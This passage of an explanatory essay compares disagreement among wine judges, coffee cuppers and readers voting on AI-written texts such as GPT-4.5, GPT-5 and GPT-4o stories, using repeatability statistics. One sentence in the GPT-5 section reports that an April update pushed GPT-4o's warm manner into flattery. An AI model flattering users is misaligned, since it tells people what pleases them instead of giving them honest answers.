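Removing the noise would cut disagreement over pairs of wines by only a third, from 39% to 26%. Noise accounts for most of the distance between two judges' scores, but a choice between two wines depends only on which one the judge scores higher. When two wines are close in quality, a small difference in taste is enough to reverse their order. Noise can also hide differences of taste, not just create false ones. In the table, repeatability (67%) is only six points higher than agreement (61%), even though noise-free judges would disagree on 26% of pairs.

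### What the correction assumes

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of repeatability. With the correlation between judges fixed at 0.34, a repeatability of 0.60 would give a corrected correlation of 0.57, and a repeatability of 0.40 would give 0.85. If repeatability were also 0.34, the corrected correlation would be 1, and noise would explain all the disagreement.

The calculation also assumes that a judge's errors on two tastings are unrelated. A judge who recognises the repeated wine may copy the earlier score, which makes repeatability look too high and lasting differences in taste look too large. If both tastings are in a single flight and the judge has a cold that day, the cold affects both scores, and the calculation counts its effect as part of the judge's lasting taste. If the tastings were on different days, it would count that effect as noise.

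Judges' errors must also be unrelated to one another, and in competitions they may not be. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) reviews influences that remain when judges can't see the label. Scores depend partly on the order of the wines. For example, a sharp, dry wine may seem more refreshing after several sweeter ones. If a whole panel tastes in the same order, this pushes everyone's scores in the same direction and makes the judges look more alike than they are. State Fair judges also receive a form listing each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar, so they may share expectations before they taste.

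Finally, both correlations should come from the same judges and similar wines. Ashton's averages combine separate studies, and correlations rise when the wines in a tasting vary more in quality. Bodington found that the correlations between pairs of State Fair judges in 2019 were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Dividing 0.6 by Ashton's repeatability of 0.50 would give 1.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1, so those two figures should not be combined. The 0.68 is therefore a rough estimate. Bodington also notes that noise varies between judges and between wines, which a single average does not show.

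### Averaging a panel

Competitions usually deal with disagreement by averaging. Gawel and Godden found that the combined scores of three tasters were more consistent than individual scores for red wines, though the benefit was less clear for whites. The expected gain is easy to calculate. If single judges correlate at r, the average scores of two separate panels of k judges should correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

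For panels of four and Ashton's 0.34, this gives 1.36 / 2.02 = 0.67.

That is hard to reconcile with Hodgson's 13 competitions, where winning gold in one appeared to be unrelated to winning gold in another. The difference may be partly because producers tend to enter their better wines, which leaves less variation in quality for panels to agree on. Gold medals also depend on scores at the top of the range, where the State Fair judges were least consistent. Ashton's average would then overstate how well panels agree about which wines deserve gold.

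Averaging removes individual taste as well as noise, just as pooling the pork votes hid the judges' opposite preferences. Some competitions go further and discard unusual scores. De Nicolò and Dubois describe the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, which exclude from a wine's result any score more than seven points from the panel's average. This protects a wine from a judge's mistake, but it also removes the score of a judge who would rate the wine just as low every time.

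### Parker, Robinson and Château Pavie 2003

The best-known quarrel in modern wine criticism may reflect such lasting differences. It concerned the red wine that Château Pavie, an estate in Saint-Émilion, Bordeaux, made after the exceptionally hot summer of 2003. When critics tasted it from the barrel in spring 2004, the American Robert Parker scored it in the high nineties out of 100. The British critic Jancis Robinson gave it 12 out of 20, called it a "ridiculous wine" and compared it to a late-harvest Zinfandel, a very ripe and often sweet Californian style. Parker replied that the wine tasted nothing like her description to him.

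Parker was known for praising ripe, concentrated wines, and Robinson complained that this one was overripe. Ripeness is a matter of style, so two critics who each score consistently could still give the same wine very different scores. But a single public tasting by each critic cannot show that this happened, because barrel samples of the same wine can vary. Later scores for a bottle they recognised would prove little, because both critics had reason to stand by their verdicts once the argument was in the newspapers.

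A proper test would serve both critics several glasses from one bottle of the 2003 Pavie, hidden among other wines and spread over several days. If Parker's scores stayed high and Robinson's stayed low, noise could not explain their disagreement. To show that ripeness was the cause, the test would also need both ripe and lean wines, and the gap between the critics' scores should widen as the wines get riper. Laboratory measurements or a panel trained to describe wines without rating them could establish how ripe each wine was.

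The critics' descriptions would help to separate differences in preference from differences in perception. In *Wine Quality Scores*, Gawel explains that tasters would always give the same scores only if they perceived a wine identically, interpreted the aspects of quality the same way and used the same criteria. If Parker and Robinson both described the Pavie as sweet and port-like but only Robinson disliked that, they would be weighing those qualities differently. Parker's reply suggests they may also have perceived or described the wine differently.

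Whether a stable difference of this kind is a problem depends on what readers want from a critic. Cardebat and Livat (2016), in *Wine experts' rating*, treat wine as a cultural good, like a film or a novel, and argue that disagreement among experts need not harm consumers who can find an expert with tastes like their own. A reader who loves ripe wines, for example, can rely on a critic who always rewards ripeness. This works only if the critic's scores for the same wine are consistent from week to week.

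### Recognising a wine and scoring it

Newspapers have used results like Hodgson's and a famous 2001 experiment by Frédéric Brochet of the University of Bordeaux to argue that wine expertise is a sham. Brochet gave 54 tasters a white wine and the same wine dyed red, and they described the dyed wine in the language of red wine. Alexander points out that the tasters were undergraduates studying winemaking and that Brochet never asked them whether the wine was red. They had to assign a list of descriptions to the two glasses, so they had to use the red-wine terms for one of them. When Pineau and colleagues hid the colour of the wines, students who ranked them by their berry aromas did much better than chance.

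Alexander's main evidence for expertise is blind identification. Master Sommelier candidates taste six unlabelled wines and have to name the grape, vintage and origin of each. About 92% fail the examination, but the criteria are too strict for the rest to have passed by guessing. At the 2017 match between Oxford and Cambridge universities, the best tasters identified the grape and country of four of the six wines. Random guessing would not explain why people who did well on the reds also tended to do well on the whites, or why most people failed on the same wines.

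Tasters' skill at identifying wines is consistent with the competition results, because identifying a wine and scoring its quality are different tasks. Tasters can check an identification against the label, so they can improve with practice. They may need only one or two distinctive aromas to recognise a grape, without judging whether those aromas are good. To score quality, a taster has to notice many attributes, weigh them and turn the result into a number, with no correct answer to learn from. Two tasters who can both recognise a Riesling every time may still disagree about whether it is too sharp, and one of them may judge the same wine differently later in the day.

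Alexander compares this to two people who prefer different styles of pizza, one Detroit and the other Chicago. Both can tell the styles apart, and neither is pretending. The comparison explains disagreement between experts better than it explains Hodgson's repeats, since a person who prefers Detroit pizza should still prefer it an hour later.

The people tested on identifying wines were also a different group from the State Fair judges. They were a few sommeliers who had passed a very hard exam and the top scorers in a student contest. Some of the judges might not be able to pass such a test. Giving the same tasters both tasks, with hidden repeats in each, would show whether those who identify wines most accurately also score them most consistently.

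## Coffee tasting: separating description from liking

Professional coffee tasters used to describe and score coffee on a single form, which dated from 2004 and had become an industry standard, according to Daily Coffee News' *SCA Officially Adopts New Cupping Forms and Standards* (2024). In November 2024 the Specialty Coffee Association, the industry's largest trade organisation, replaced it with two forms, one for describing a coffee and one for judging it. Separate forms make it easier to see whether two experts who score a coffee differently have tasted different things or simply like different things.

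### What the old score mixed together

Professional coffee tasters, known as cuppers, brew several cups of each coffee separately. They smell the grounds and the brew, then slurp the coffee from a spoon as it cools. On the 2004 form, they rated aspects such as flavour and acidity from 6 ("good") to 10, and these ratings determined a total score out of 100. Buyers and sellers wrote the total into contracts. Cuppers wrote descriptions in the notes, but some gave coffees extremely high or low scores without describing them at all.

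The Specialty Coffee Association's *A System to Assess Coffee Value* (2024) describes the old form as "a jumble of sensory tests". Some questions concerned intensity, which cuppers can learn to rate the same way. Others concerned quality, which depends on preference, and a few needed only a yes or no. Suppose two cuppers both find a coffee strongly acidic, but one loves the acidity and the other finds it harsh. Their totals will differ, and a reader of the totals can't tell that they agreed about the taste. When the association surveyed more than 1,500 users, about half thought the form was mainly subjective and about half mainly objective.

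Bradley had already separated these purposes in 1953, in the article on taste testing, by dividing taste panels into four types.

| Panel | Members | What the panel decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting differences | Three to ten good judges, usually trained | Whether products differ, for example after a change of packaging |
| Quality control | A small, experienced, long-standing panel | Whether a product still matches its standard |
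| Consumer preference | Many untrained people who represent the market | Which product people prefer |
| Quality evaluation | A very small number of official graders | What score a product deserves on a scale that should stay the same for years |

The 2004 form resembles Bradley's quality evaluation, in which graders combine several measurements into a weighted average. Bradley found no satisfactory way to choose the weights. They could be estimated statistically from products whose true grades were already known, but those grades would come from graders using the existing weights. A consumer panel avoids the problem by asking people what they prefer, but a few graders cannot represent a whole market.

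### Two forms and a new total

On the new descriptive form, cuppers rate the intensity of seven aspects from 0 to 15: fragrance (the smell of the dry grounds), aroma (the smell of the brew), flavour, aftertaste, acidity, sweetness and mouthfeel. A high number means the aspect is strong, whether or not the cupper likes it. Cuppers also tick words such as "floral", "berry" or "cocoa", up to five for the smell and five for the flavour, and can add their own. If a coffee smells strongly of fruit and faintly of chocolate, they tick both words but give a single number for the whole fragrance. In traditional descriptive analysis, the laboratory method behind the form, tasters rate the fruit and the chocolate separately. The coffee form records less detail, but cuppers have fewer scales to learn.

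The second form, which the association calls "affective", records liking. Cuppers rate the quality of the same seven aspects, and of the coffee overall, from 1 (extremely low) to 9 (extremely high). These eight ratings produce a total:

total = 52.75 + 0.65625 × (sum of the eight ratings) − 2 × (cups unlike the rest) − 4 × (defective cups)

Eight ratings of 5, the neutral midpoint, give a total of 79, and eight 9s give 100. The new total therefore looks like the old one, but Schwarz, who holds a widely recognised coffee-tasting licence as a Q Grader, thinks the two have nothing in common (*"Evolved Q" and the new Coffee Value Assessment*).

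The new total can still hide a trade-off. A coffee that scores 9 for acidity and 3 for mouthfeel gets the same total as one that scores 6 for both, because the formula weights every aspect equally. The association hopes contracts will eventually rely on descriptions instead of a single score.

The liking form also lets cuppers rate a coffee by either their own preference or that of a market they know. A buyer who dislikes earthy coffee but has customers who prize it could honestly give it a low or a high rating. Unless two cuppers say whose preference they used, their scores may differ only because they rated by different people's preferences.

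The change became more controversial in April 2025, when the association announced that it would take over the Q Grader licence and base it on the new forms. Nearly 10,000 people in more than 100 countries had trained as Q Graders for arabica, the main specialty coffee species. In Fresh Cup's *The SCA’s Q Program Takeover Leaves the Coffee Industry Divided*, the importer Ruth Ann Church compares the result to the Tower of Babel, and Nico Herr, who exports coffee from Uganda, says the industry has lost its common language. Few companies had adopted the forms by then, although national coffee bodies in Colombia, Brazil and Indonesia had agreed to use them. Chapman Gibbs makes nearly the opposite complaint in *The new CVA*, arguing that the old form favoured the bright, clean taste of washed arabicas and that, under the new one, an organisation based in a coffee-consuming country still sets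 the standards that producers must meet.

Church and Herr have a point, because a shared score lets an exporter and a distant buyer discuss a coffee before the buyer has tasted it. But cuppers who learned to reward the same style would agree on scores even if many drinkers preferred another. A shared description could serve much of the same purpose without requiring shared preferences, if cuppers use the words and numbers in the same way.

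### How a panel learns to describe

In descriptive analysis, a trained panel rates the strength of separate attributes without saying what it likes. Training usually begins with a triangle test to screen candidates. Each candidate tastes three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. Someone who tastes no difference will be right a third of the time, so a short test lets in too many guessers. In a test of six trials, one guesser in ten would get at least four right.

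Bradley suggests continuing until the evidence is clear, and gives an example with two boundaries. In it, a candidate passes when

correct answers ≥ 0.53 × tests taken + 2.87

and fails when

correct answers ≤ 0.53 × tests taken − 2.87.

These boundaries give a 5% chance of accepting someone who is right only 40% of the time, and a 5% chance of rejecting someone who is right 65% of the time. A candidate who is always right passes after seven tests, and one who is always wrong fails after six. Borderline candidates need about 21 tests on average.

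The panel next has to agree on a vocabulary. Members taste a wide range of products, list the words that come to mind, merge words with the same meaning and drop those that express approval. "Elegant" and "funky" are both unsuitable. The Specialty Coffee Association notes that "funky" is praise to some people and a warning to others, and it allows such words only in the notes on the liking form. Coffee panels can save time by starting from a published flavour wheel, which groups words such as "lemon" and "orange" under "citrus fruit".

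People can mean different things by the same word, so the panel links each term to a physical reference sample. The Specialty Coffee Association's final descriptive standard, *Coffee Value Assessment* (2024), uses a 0.04% solution of citric acid in water for "sour", a 0.52% solution of sugar for "sweet", and coffee with a little butter for an oily mouthfeel. A 2023 trial version of the form included "dry acidity" and "sweet acidity", but the association removed both because it had no reference samples for them and they had confused some users.

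References can also fix the numbers on a scale. The food researchers who complained of a "rubber yardstick" recommended more than one fixed standard, at chosen points on the scale. With only one, such as a solution that everyone must call 5, tasters can still disagree about how much stronger a 10 should be. A second solution, fixed at 10, also sets the size of the steps between 5 and 10. Thermometers work the same way, since the freezing point of water alone does not determine how large a degree is.

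Panel members then work separately, tasting coded samples in different orders. They rate the same products in several sessions without knowing which are repeats, much as the State Fair judges did with wine.

### Reading the panel's scores

The invented ratings below show how repeated sessions reveal different problems. Four tasters each rate the acidity of a Kenyan and a Brazilian coffee from 0 to 15, once in each of two sessions.

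| Taster | Kenyan, sessions 1 and 2 | Brazilian, sessions 1 and 2 | Average difference (Kenyan − Brazilian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 6, 6 | +4 |
| B | 13, 13 | 9, 9 | +4 |
| C | 5, 11 | 9, 3 | +2 |
| D | 6, 6 | 10, 10 | −4 |

Tasters A and B both rate the Kenyan coffee four points more acidic than the Brazilian, though B gives both coffees higher scores. C changes its ranking of which coffee is more acidic from one session to the next. D is perfectly consistent but rates the Brazilian coffee as more acidic.

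Analysis of variance, the method Hodgson used for the wine panels, can measure each of these separately. The 16 ratings average 8.5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 124. The difference between the two coffees' averages accounts for only 9 of this total. Differences between the tasters' average ratings, such as B's high numbers, account for 36. Another 43 comes from tasters seeing different gaps between the coffees, which statisticians call an interaction between product and taster. The remaining 36 comes from C, the only taster whose ratings changed between sessions.

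The analyst then checks whether the interaction is larger than inconsistency alone would produce. She divides each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons behind it, which gives 43/3 = 14.3 for the interaction and 36/8 = 4.5 for the changes between sessions. The ratio, 3.2, is too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. D's disagreement would be obvious without C on the panel, so one inconsistent taster can hide another's lasting difference.

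The calculation assumes that all tasters' errors are about equally large, which is clearly untrue of C. Bradley warns that tired tasters can violate this assumption and that scores may not be independent of one another. An interaction doesn't always mean that tasters rank the products differently. If a taster used only the middle of the scale and rated the Kenyan coffee 9 and the Brazilian 7, the smaller gap would add to the interaction even though the order was the same as A's. An analyst therefore needs to look at the ratings as well as the test result.

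If the form is descriptive, D may be confusing acidity with bitterness, and tasting the citric acid reference again could correct this. If the same numbers were ratings of liking, D would prefer the Brazilian coffee and there would be nothing to correct. A vote between two chatbot answers is also a judgment of liking, so when two voters disagree, their votes do not show whether they noticed different things in the answers.

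The Specialty Coffee Association reports that in its pilot tests professional cuppers described coffee reliably after a few hours of training, and it expects further training to increase agreement. It gives no figures for agreement before and after training. The cuppers had years of practice, and most had some earlier descriptive training, so a few hours might help beginners much less. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need blind ratings of the same coffees before and after the course, both from the trainees and from a second group that practised for the same time without references or feedback.

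### A smell that some people cannot detect

Training cannot help a taster describe something they cannot smell. In 2008, Australian researchers identified rotundone as the compound that gives some Shiraz wines their peppery aroma. They added known amounts to wine and water and asked a sensory panel to smell the samples. About 80% of the panel were very sensitive to it, with detection thresholds of 16 nanograms per litre in red wine and 8 in water. The other 20% could not detect it in water even at 4,000 nanograms per litre, the highest concentration tested and 500 times the threshold for the rest of the panel.

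Alan Pollnitz, one of the researchers, says in Chemistry World's *Peppery flavour compound discovered in Australian Shiraz wines* that gaps like this are not uncommon. People sharing a bottle may experience it very differently. If a fifth of people can't smell rotundone, exactly one person can smell it in 32% of random pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and a panel of eight has an 83% chance of including someone who can't.

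This difference in perception would appear in the panel's data as lasting disagreement about which wines are peppery, but averaging the ratings conceals it. If eight tasters rate a wine's pepperiness at 10 and two rate it at 0, the average is 8, although no one rated it 8. The average can still rise reliably with the amount of rotundone, because the zeros lower it without reversing the trend.

A triangle test with rotundone in the odd sample would identify the people who cannot smell it, but a test with other substances might not. A winemaker measuring pepperiness would have good reason to leave them off the panel. The remaining tasters would agree more closely, but their description would not apply to roughly one drinker in five.

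### Mapping preferences

People who agree on how something tastes may still disagree on whether they like it. In *How Do Cuppers Cup?*, Berny and Fernández-Alduenda asked eight highly experienced cuppers to score 39 coffees. To keep other differences small, they chose 36 experimental varieties from one Costa Rican farm and had all the coffees roasted in one place. The other three were commercial coffees, which the cuppers unknowingly scored more than once. Each cupper used the 2004 protocol, tasted the coffees in a different random order and wrote down any flavours they noticed.

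The cuppers' totals for the repeated coffees were highly consistent. Some cuppers generally gave higher scores than others, which reflects how they used the scale. There were also signs that the cuppers preferred different varieties, but the interaction between variety and cupper had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that an interaction at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if they all had the same preferences.

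Berny and Fernández-Alduenda then drew a preference map, a chart that shows which tasters like the same products. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the few dimensions along which the scores vary most. Each coffee becomes a point on the chart, and each cupper becomes a line pointing towards the coffees that person scored highly. Lines close together represent similar preferences, and lines in opposite directions represent opposed ones. Analysts can then compare the coffees' positions with their descriptions to work out which flavours each group of cuppers likes.

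Five cuppers formed one group and two formed another, while cupper 3 scored the coffees in roughly the reverse order. The cuppers' notes may explain why. On average, cupper 3 gave lower scores to coffees they described as fruity, while everyone else scored fruity coffees higher. Under the old system, colleagues would probably have dismissed cupper 3 as poorly calibrated. Berny and Fernández-Alduenda point out that cupper 3 is a buyer, so a supplier might do better to learn what cupper 3 wants.

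The repeat scores were consistent, so these differences are unlikely to be all noise, but the repeats covered only three of the coffees. Berny and Fernández-Alduenda sorted the cuppers and coffees into groups by cluster analysis, which finds groups even in random scores. They then compared the groups using the same scores, so some contrast was inevitable. A stronger test would be to form the groups from half the coffees and check whether those groups predict scores for the rest. The descriptions came from the cuppers' own notes, so cupper 3 may have used "fruit" for something the others would have called fermented. Berny and Fernández-Alduenda planned a larger study of 230 coffees, with feedback from 40 companies in 20 countries.

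If such groups exist among consumers, choosing the product with the highest average rating can be a mistake. Suppose that half of customers love fruity coffee and half dislike it, and that a company tests three blends:

| Blend | Fruit lovers' rating | Others' rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fruity | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Not fruity | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Slightly fruity | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The slightly fruity blend has the highest average rating, but it is no customer's favorite. Selling the other two would give every customer a coffee they rate at 9.

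### Does calibration teach tasters to conform?

When a panel agrees more after training, its members may have become better at noticing what is in the cup, but they may also have learned what the others expect them to write. The Specialty Coffee Association recommends using a group's descriptive ratings as a reference for each cupper's performance, which gives cuppers an incentive to follow the group. In the association's pilot studies, cuppers who worked along the same supply chain tended to judge quality similarly. They may have shared tastes from the start or learned what their customers wanted.

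The traditional terms for coffee's acids can mislead. Cuppers may call a coffee's acidity "malic" when it reminds them of green apples, which contain malic acid. The coffee association warns that they are quite likely tasting a different acid, and that a coffee with a "phosphoric" taste may contain very little phosphoric acid. Schwarz reports that people can recognise only citric acid and, just barely, vinegar. Even so, trainees could learn to call the same coffees "malic" and agree very closely.

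Conventions can also stop experts from noticing something real. Chemists look for aroma compounds by separating a sample into its components, which people sniff as they emerge one by one from a machine. Pollnitz says flavour companies had a rule of thumb, "don't sniff past vanilla", because vanilla is typically the last flavour compound to emerge. Rotundone emerges after it, which helps explain why chemists took so long to find it.

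Researchers can test whether a panel is responding to anything beyond its own conventions by serving unlabelled samples with different amounts of a compound and checking whether the ratings rise with the amount. Tasters who had learned only to agree with each other would not know which samples to rate higher. Ratings of pepperiness in Shiraz do well on a similar test. *Determination of rotundone, the pepper aroma impact compound, in grapes and wine* (Siebert, Wood and colleagues, 2008) describes how to measure rotundone with laboratory instruments, and panels' average ratings of black pepper aroma closely followed its concentration in both grapes and wine.

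The choice of reference is still a convention. Between June 2024 and its final standard, the association raised the citric acid in its "sour" reference from 0.015% to 0.04% and cut the sugar in its "sweet" reference from 1% to 0.52%. Panels trained on the two versions might use the words slightly differently, but anyone could mix the solutions and compare them. "Juicy" acidity has no reference sample, so no one can check its meaning this way. The cuppers in Berny and Fernández-Alduenda's study all gave higher scores to coffees they called juicy, but they may not have meant the same thing by it.

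## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and readers who could not agree

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, posted five pairs of unlabeled answers to creative prompts on Twitter for readers to vote on. Each pair had one answer from GPT-4.5 and one from the older GPT-4. Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5's answer every time and expected voters to do the same. GPT-4.5 got 56% of the votes in the first round, 43% in the second and 35% in the third, according to Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025). It got about 35% in each of the last two rounds.

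Karpathy attributed the result to "high taste". According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 Reviewed* (2025), he had noticed a punchier roast and more sophisticated rhymes that casual voters missed, and one person replied that the voters had poor taste. A critic objected that the paired answers were nearly alike, since both models had written unfunny stand-up and childish poetry.

If voters had been unable to tell the answers apart, each round should have ended near 50%. Even with only 100 voters choosing at random, a given model would get 35% or less of the vote well under 1% of the time. So most voters did notice a difference, and it made them prefer the older model.

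The taste explanation is harder to test because the published totals do not link one person's five votes. A minority with a lasting preference for GPT-4.5 would have chosen it round after round. If people's votes in different rounds were unrelated, about 1% would have picked GPT-4.5 all five times (0.56 × 0.43 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35). With a loyal minority, the figure could be as high as 35%. The totals are consistent with both cases.

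A loyal minority might also have different rather than better taste. Mowshowitz (2025), in *On GPT-4.5*, warns that "taste" can come to mean whatever people with taste prefer. Mowshowitz credits GPT-4.5 with excellent taste, yet picked the older model's answer in three of the five rounds, thinking both answers were bad each time. Karpathy prepared the pairs, so he presumably knew which model wrote each answer. He also admitted that such informal impressions rest on small samples and are open to confirmation bias.

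OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that the company's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, on 57 to 63% of queries, depending on the type of query. OpenAI did not say how often its testers agreed, so these figures, like the 60% win rate in the earlier example, could come from testers who were unsure or from testers with firm but opposite preferences. Mowshowitz wanted to see the same test with an "about the same" option.

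GPT-4.5 also beat GPT-4o on all seven benchmarks for which OpenAI gave both scores, covering factual knowledge, science, mathematics, languages, images and coding. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) identifies the older model in Karpathy's poll as GPT-4o, although Karpathy called it GPT-4. If Willison is right, voters mostly preferred the model that scored lower on all seven. None of the benchmarks scored jokes or verse, so the voters were judging qualities that the benchmarks did not measure.

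Some experts reached opposite verdicts on GPT-4.5 without disputing each other's facts. Mowshowitz quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who was more positive than almost anyone else. Cowen saw the model as an attempt to improve only aesthetics, which he considered extremely hard. The forecaster Eli Lifland thought it was little better than GPT-4o, at about 15 times the price, and worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

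### Was GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o?

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, and many users complained that GPT-5 read "colder". GPT-4o had a warm manner, which an update that April had pushed into flattery. The complaints about GPT-5 concerned style and were mostly anecdotes from users who knew which model they were reading.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on readers who did not know which was which. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, meaning that it was trained to work through a problem in text before answering, while GPT-4o is not. The paper also compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share a base model, the reasoning model R1 and its counterpart V3.

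The researchers chose seven students of English or psychology from 70 applicants as readers and trained them online on five attributes of a story. Each model wrote stories of about 500 words from the same 20 premises. GPT-5 wrote at two levels of reasoning effort, which made 60 pairs of stories in total. For every pair, each reader chose the better story on each attribute and then overall, with no ties allowed.

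| Share of votes for the reasoning model | GPT-5 against GPT-4o | GPT-5 (high effort) against GPT-4o | R1 against V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 55.7% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Provoking emotion | 70.7% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Empathy | 68.6% | 69.3% | 52.9% |
| Engagement | 58.6% | 65.0% | 39.3% |
| Narrative complexity | 55.0% | 52.9% | 58.6% |
| Overall preference | 60.0% | 62.9% | 42.9% |
| 95% interval for overall preference | 43.4–77.5% | 45.7–80.8% | 27.4–57.5% |

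All three intervals in the last row include 50%, so the study did not establish an overall preference in any of the comparisons. It does count against the idea that GPT-5 writes coldly, because readers more often found empathy and emotion in GPT-5's stories, and both intervals for empathy were entirely above 50%. However, the prompt told every model to write as an author famous for emotionally rich stories, and a model can do that well and still sound curt to someone who has just failed a test.

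GPT-5's lead may be partly due to style. Its sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and it tended to win more votes in pairs where the gap was wider.

The November intervals are wide because there were only seven readers. A September 2026 version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* had reported the same 60.0% with an interval of 52.6% to 69.5%, which excludes 50%. That interval is barely wider than the 52% to 68% obtained by treating all 140 votes as independent. The votes are not independent, because each reader cast 20 of them and some readers favoured GPT-5 throughout. The November intervals better reflect how much the result could vary with seven new readers.

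### How little the readers shared

The alpha of 0.07 mentioned earlier is an average over the six questions. For overall preference alone, alpha was 0.04, and two readers agreed 51.9% of the time.

An earlier study used the same five attributes on 97 stories, written by people or by language models from 2023. The average rating of five readers had a reliability of 0.60, meaning that about 60% of the variation in those averages reflected real differences between stories. For the new pairs, the researchers estimate a reliability of 0.27 for five readers. The reliability of a single reader's rating fell from 0.24 to 0.08. Based on a standard formula relating reliability to the number of raters, it would take about 18 readers per pair to reach 0.60 again.

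Besides the closeness of the stories, the two studies differ in how readers judged them. The earlier readers rated single stories on a five-point scale, while the later ones only chose between two stories, which records less information. The fall in agreement looked much steeper in the September version, which compared the alpha of 0.07 with an alpha of about 0.72 for the older study. The 0.72 is hard to reconcile with the 0.24 that the researchers later calculated for a single reader.

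As in the wine tastings, reliability falls when the items become more alike. The remaining disagreement could be taste or noise. In the November version, the researchers argue that it is "structured", meaning that readers have stable but different ways of judging. In September they were more cautious about the same votes, and listed noise, fatigue and a rubric too coarse for close pairs among the possible causes.

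### Lasting leanings

No reader saw the same story twice, so the study cannot directly measure whether a reader would make the same choice again. The readers' totals provide some indirect evidence. Reader 1 chose the reasoning model in 36.7% of the 60 pairs, and reader 7 chose it in 80%. The totals were further apart in the 40 pairs that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

| Reader | Times the reader chose GPT-5, out of 40 | Lowest repeatability consistent with that total |
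|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 53% |
| 2 | 23 | 51% |
| 3 | 23 | 51% |
| 4 | 16 | 52% |
| 5 | 28 | 58% |
| 6 | 31 | 65% |
| 7 | 36 | 82% |

If all seven readers had the same fixed chance of choosing GPT-5's story each time, totals this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 studies (chi-square 37.3 with 6 degrees of freedom). A habit of choosing the left-hand story could explain reader 7's total only if GPT-5's story was nearly always on the left, which is unlikely because the researchers randomised the sides. Some readers must have consistently liked or disliked something in GPT-5's writing.

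The totals alone prove little, as the last column shows. Suppose reader 7 ignored the details of each pair and had a 90% chance of picking GPT-5 every time. On seeing the pairs again, that reader would repeat, on average, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the choices. A reader who responded to the details would repeat more, so 82% is the minimum for reader 7. For the whole group, after allowing for luck in the totals, the minimum is about 58%, and the true figure could be anywhere from there to 100%.

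The researchers' other checks are weaker. They timed the readers and found a steady pace, with medians from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. But the fastest reader, a student of English, would have had to read nearly 600 words a minute even if giving the six answers took no time. Removing any one reader changed the overall result by at most 4.1 points, but removing a reader who answered at random would not change it much either.

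They also cite three pairs on which all seven readers agreed as evidence that readers converge when one story is clearly better. If every reader had chosen by coin toss, 60 pairs would produce about one unanimous pair on average, and three or more about 7% of the time.

### Different weights or a halo?

A lasting leaning could come from different weightings, and the researchers tried to measure these. For each reader they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the overall preference from the five attribute choices:

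log-odds of preferring a story = constant + weight₁ × choice₁ + … + weight₅ × choice₅

Each choice records which story the reader picked on that attribute. A large weight means the reader's overall preference usually matched their choice on that attribute. Readers 1 and 3 relied more on engagement and authenticity, while readers 4 and 7 gave fairly high weights to every attribute. The researchers found similar groups when they used Cohen's kappa to compare each attribute choice with the overall choice. But both methods use the same answers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Differences can also easily arise by chance when six numbers are estimated from 60 votes.

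Readers hardly agreed about the individual attributes, so differences in how they weighted those attributes cannot fully explain why they disagreed about the overall winner. Two readers made the same choice 52.5% of the time on authenticity, 53.3% on engagement and 52.1% on narrative complexity. Agreement was highest on empathy, at 59.2%. These readers had only written definitions to work from, while the coffee tasters had reference samples. Asking whether a story is engaging is also close to asking whether the reader liked it.

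The overall question came last on the same form as the attributes, so the answers may reflect a halo effect, where a general impression influences judgments of separate qualities. A reader who has decided that story A is better may tick A for empathy and authenticity too. Conversely, someone who has just ticked A four times may feel obliged to prefer it overall, and Bradley's pudding tasters may have done the same.

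For six of the seven readers, the attribute closest to the overall preference had a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. The researchers note that random answers would not produce this. That holds if each question is answered at random separately, but one random choice per pair could produce the same result. Suppose a reader tosses a coin to pick a favourite in each pair, then gives each attribute to the favourite 80% of the time. Each attribute matches the overall choice 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The answers look coherent, and the regression gives all five attributes positive weights. But if shown the same pair a week later, this reader would repeat the overall choice only half the time.

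Readers' comments have the same limitation. On one GPT-5 pair, reader 1 praised the first story's imagery and dialogue and found the second's tone odd. Reader 7 thought the first merely followed the prompt step by step and the second built up its characters. They may well have been looking for different things, but people write such comments to explain a choice they have already made, and they could write an equally sensible one for the opposite choice.

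To distinguish differences in how readers weight attributes from a halo effect, researchers could have a different group of readers rate the attributes. If reader 1's overall votes followed that group's ratings of engagement, while reader 7's followed its ratings of emotion, a halo effect within one sitting could not explain the difference. The coffee association's separate forms for description and liking serve a similar purpose, although the same cupper may fill in both.

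### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does measure repeatability, but for a different kind of comparison. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to personal details about the participant and one without. Participants could rate one answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

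| First judgment | Same side after three days | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

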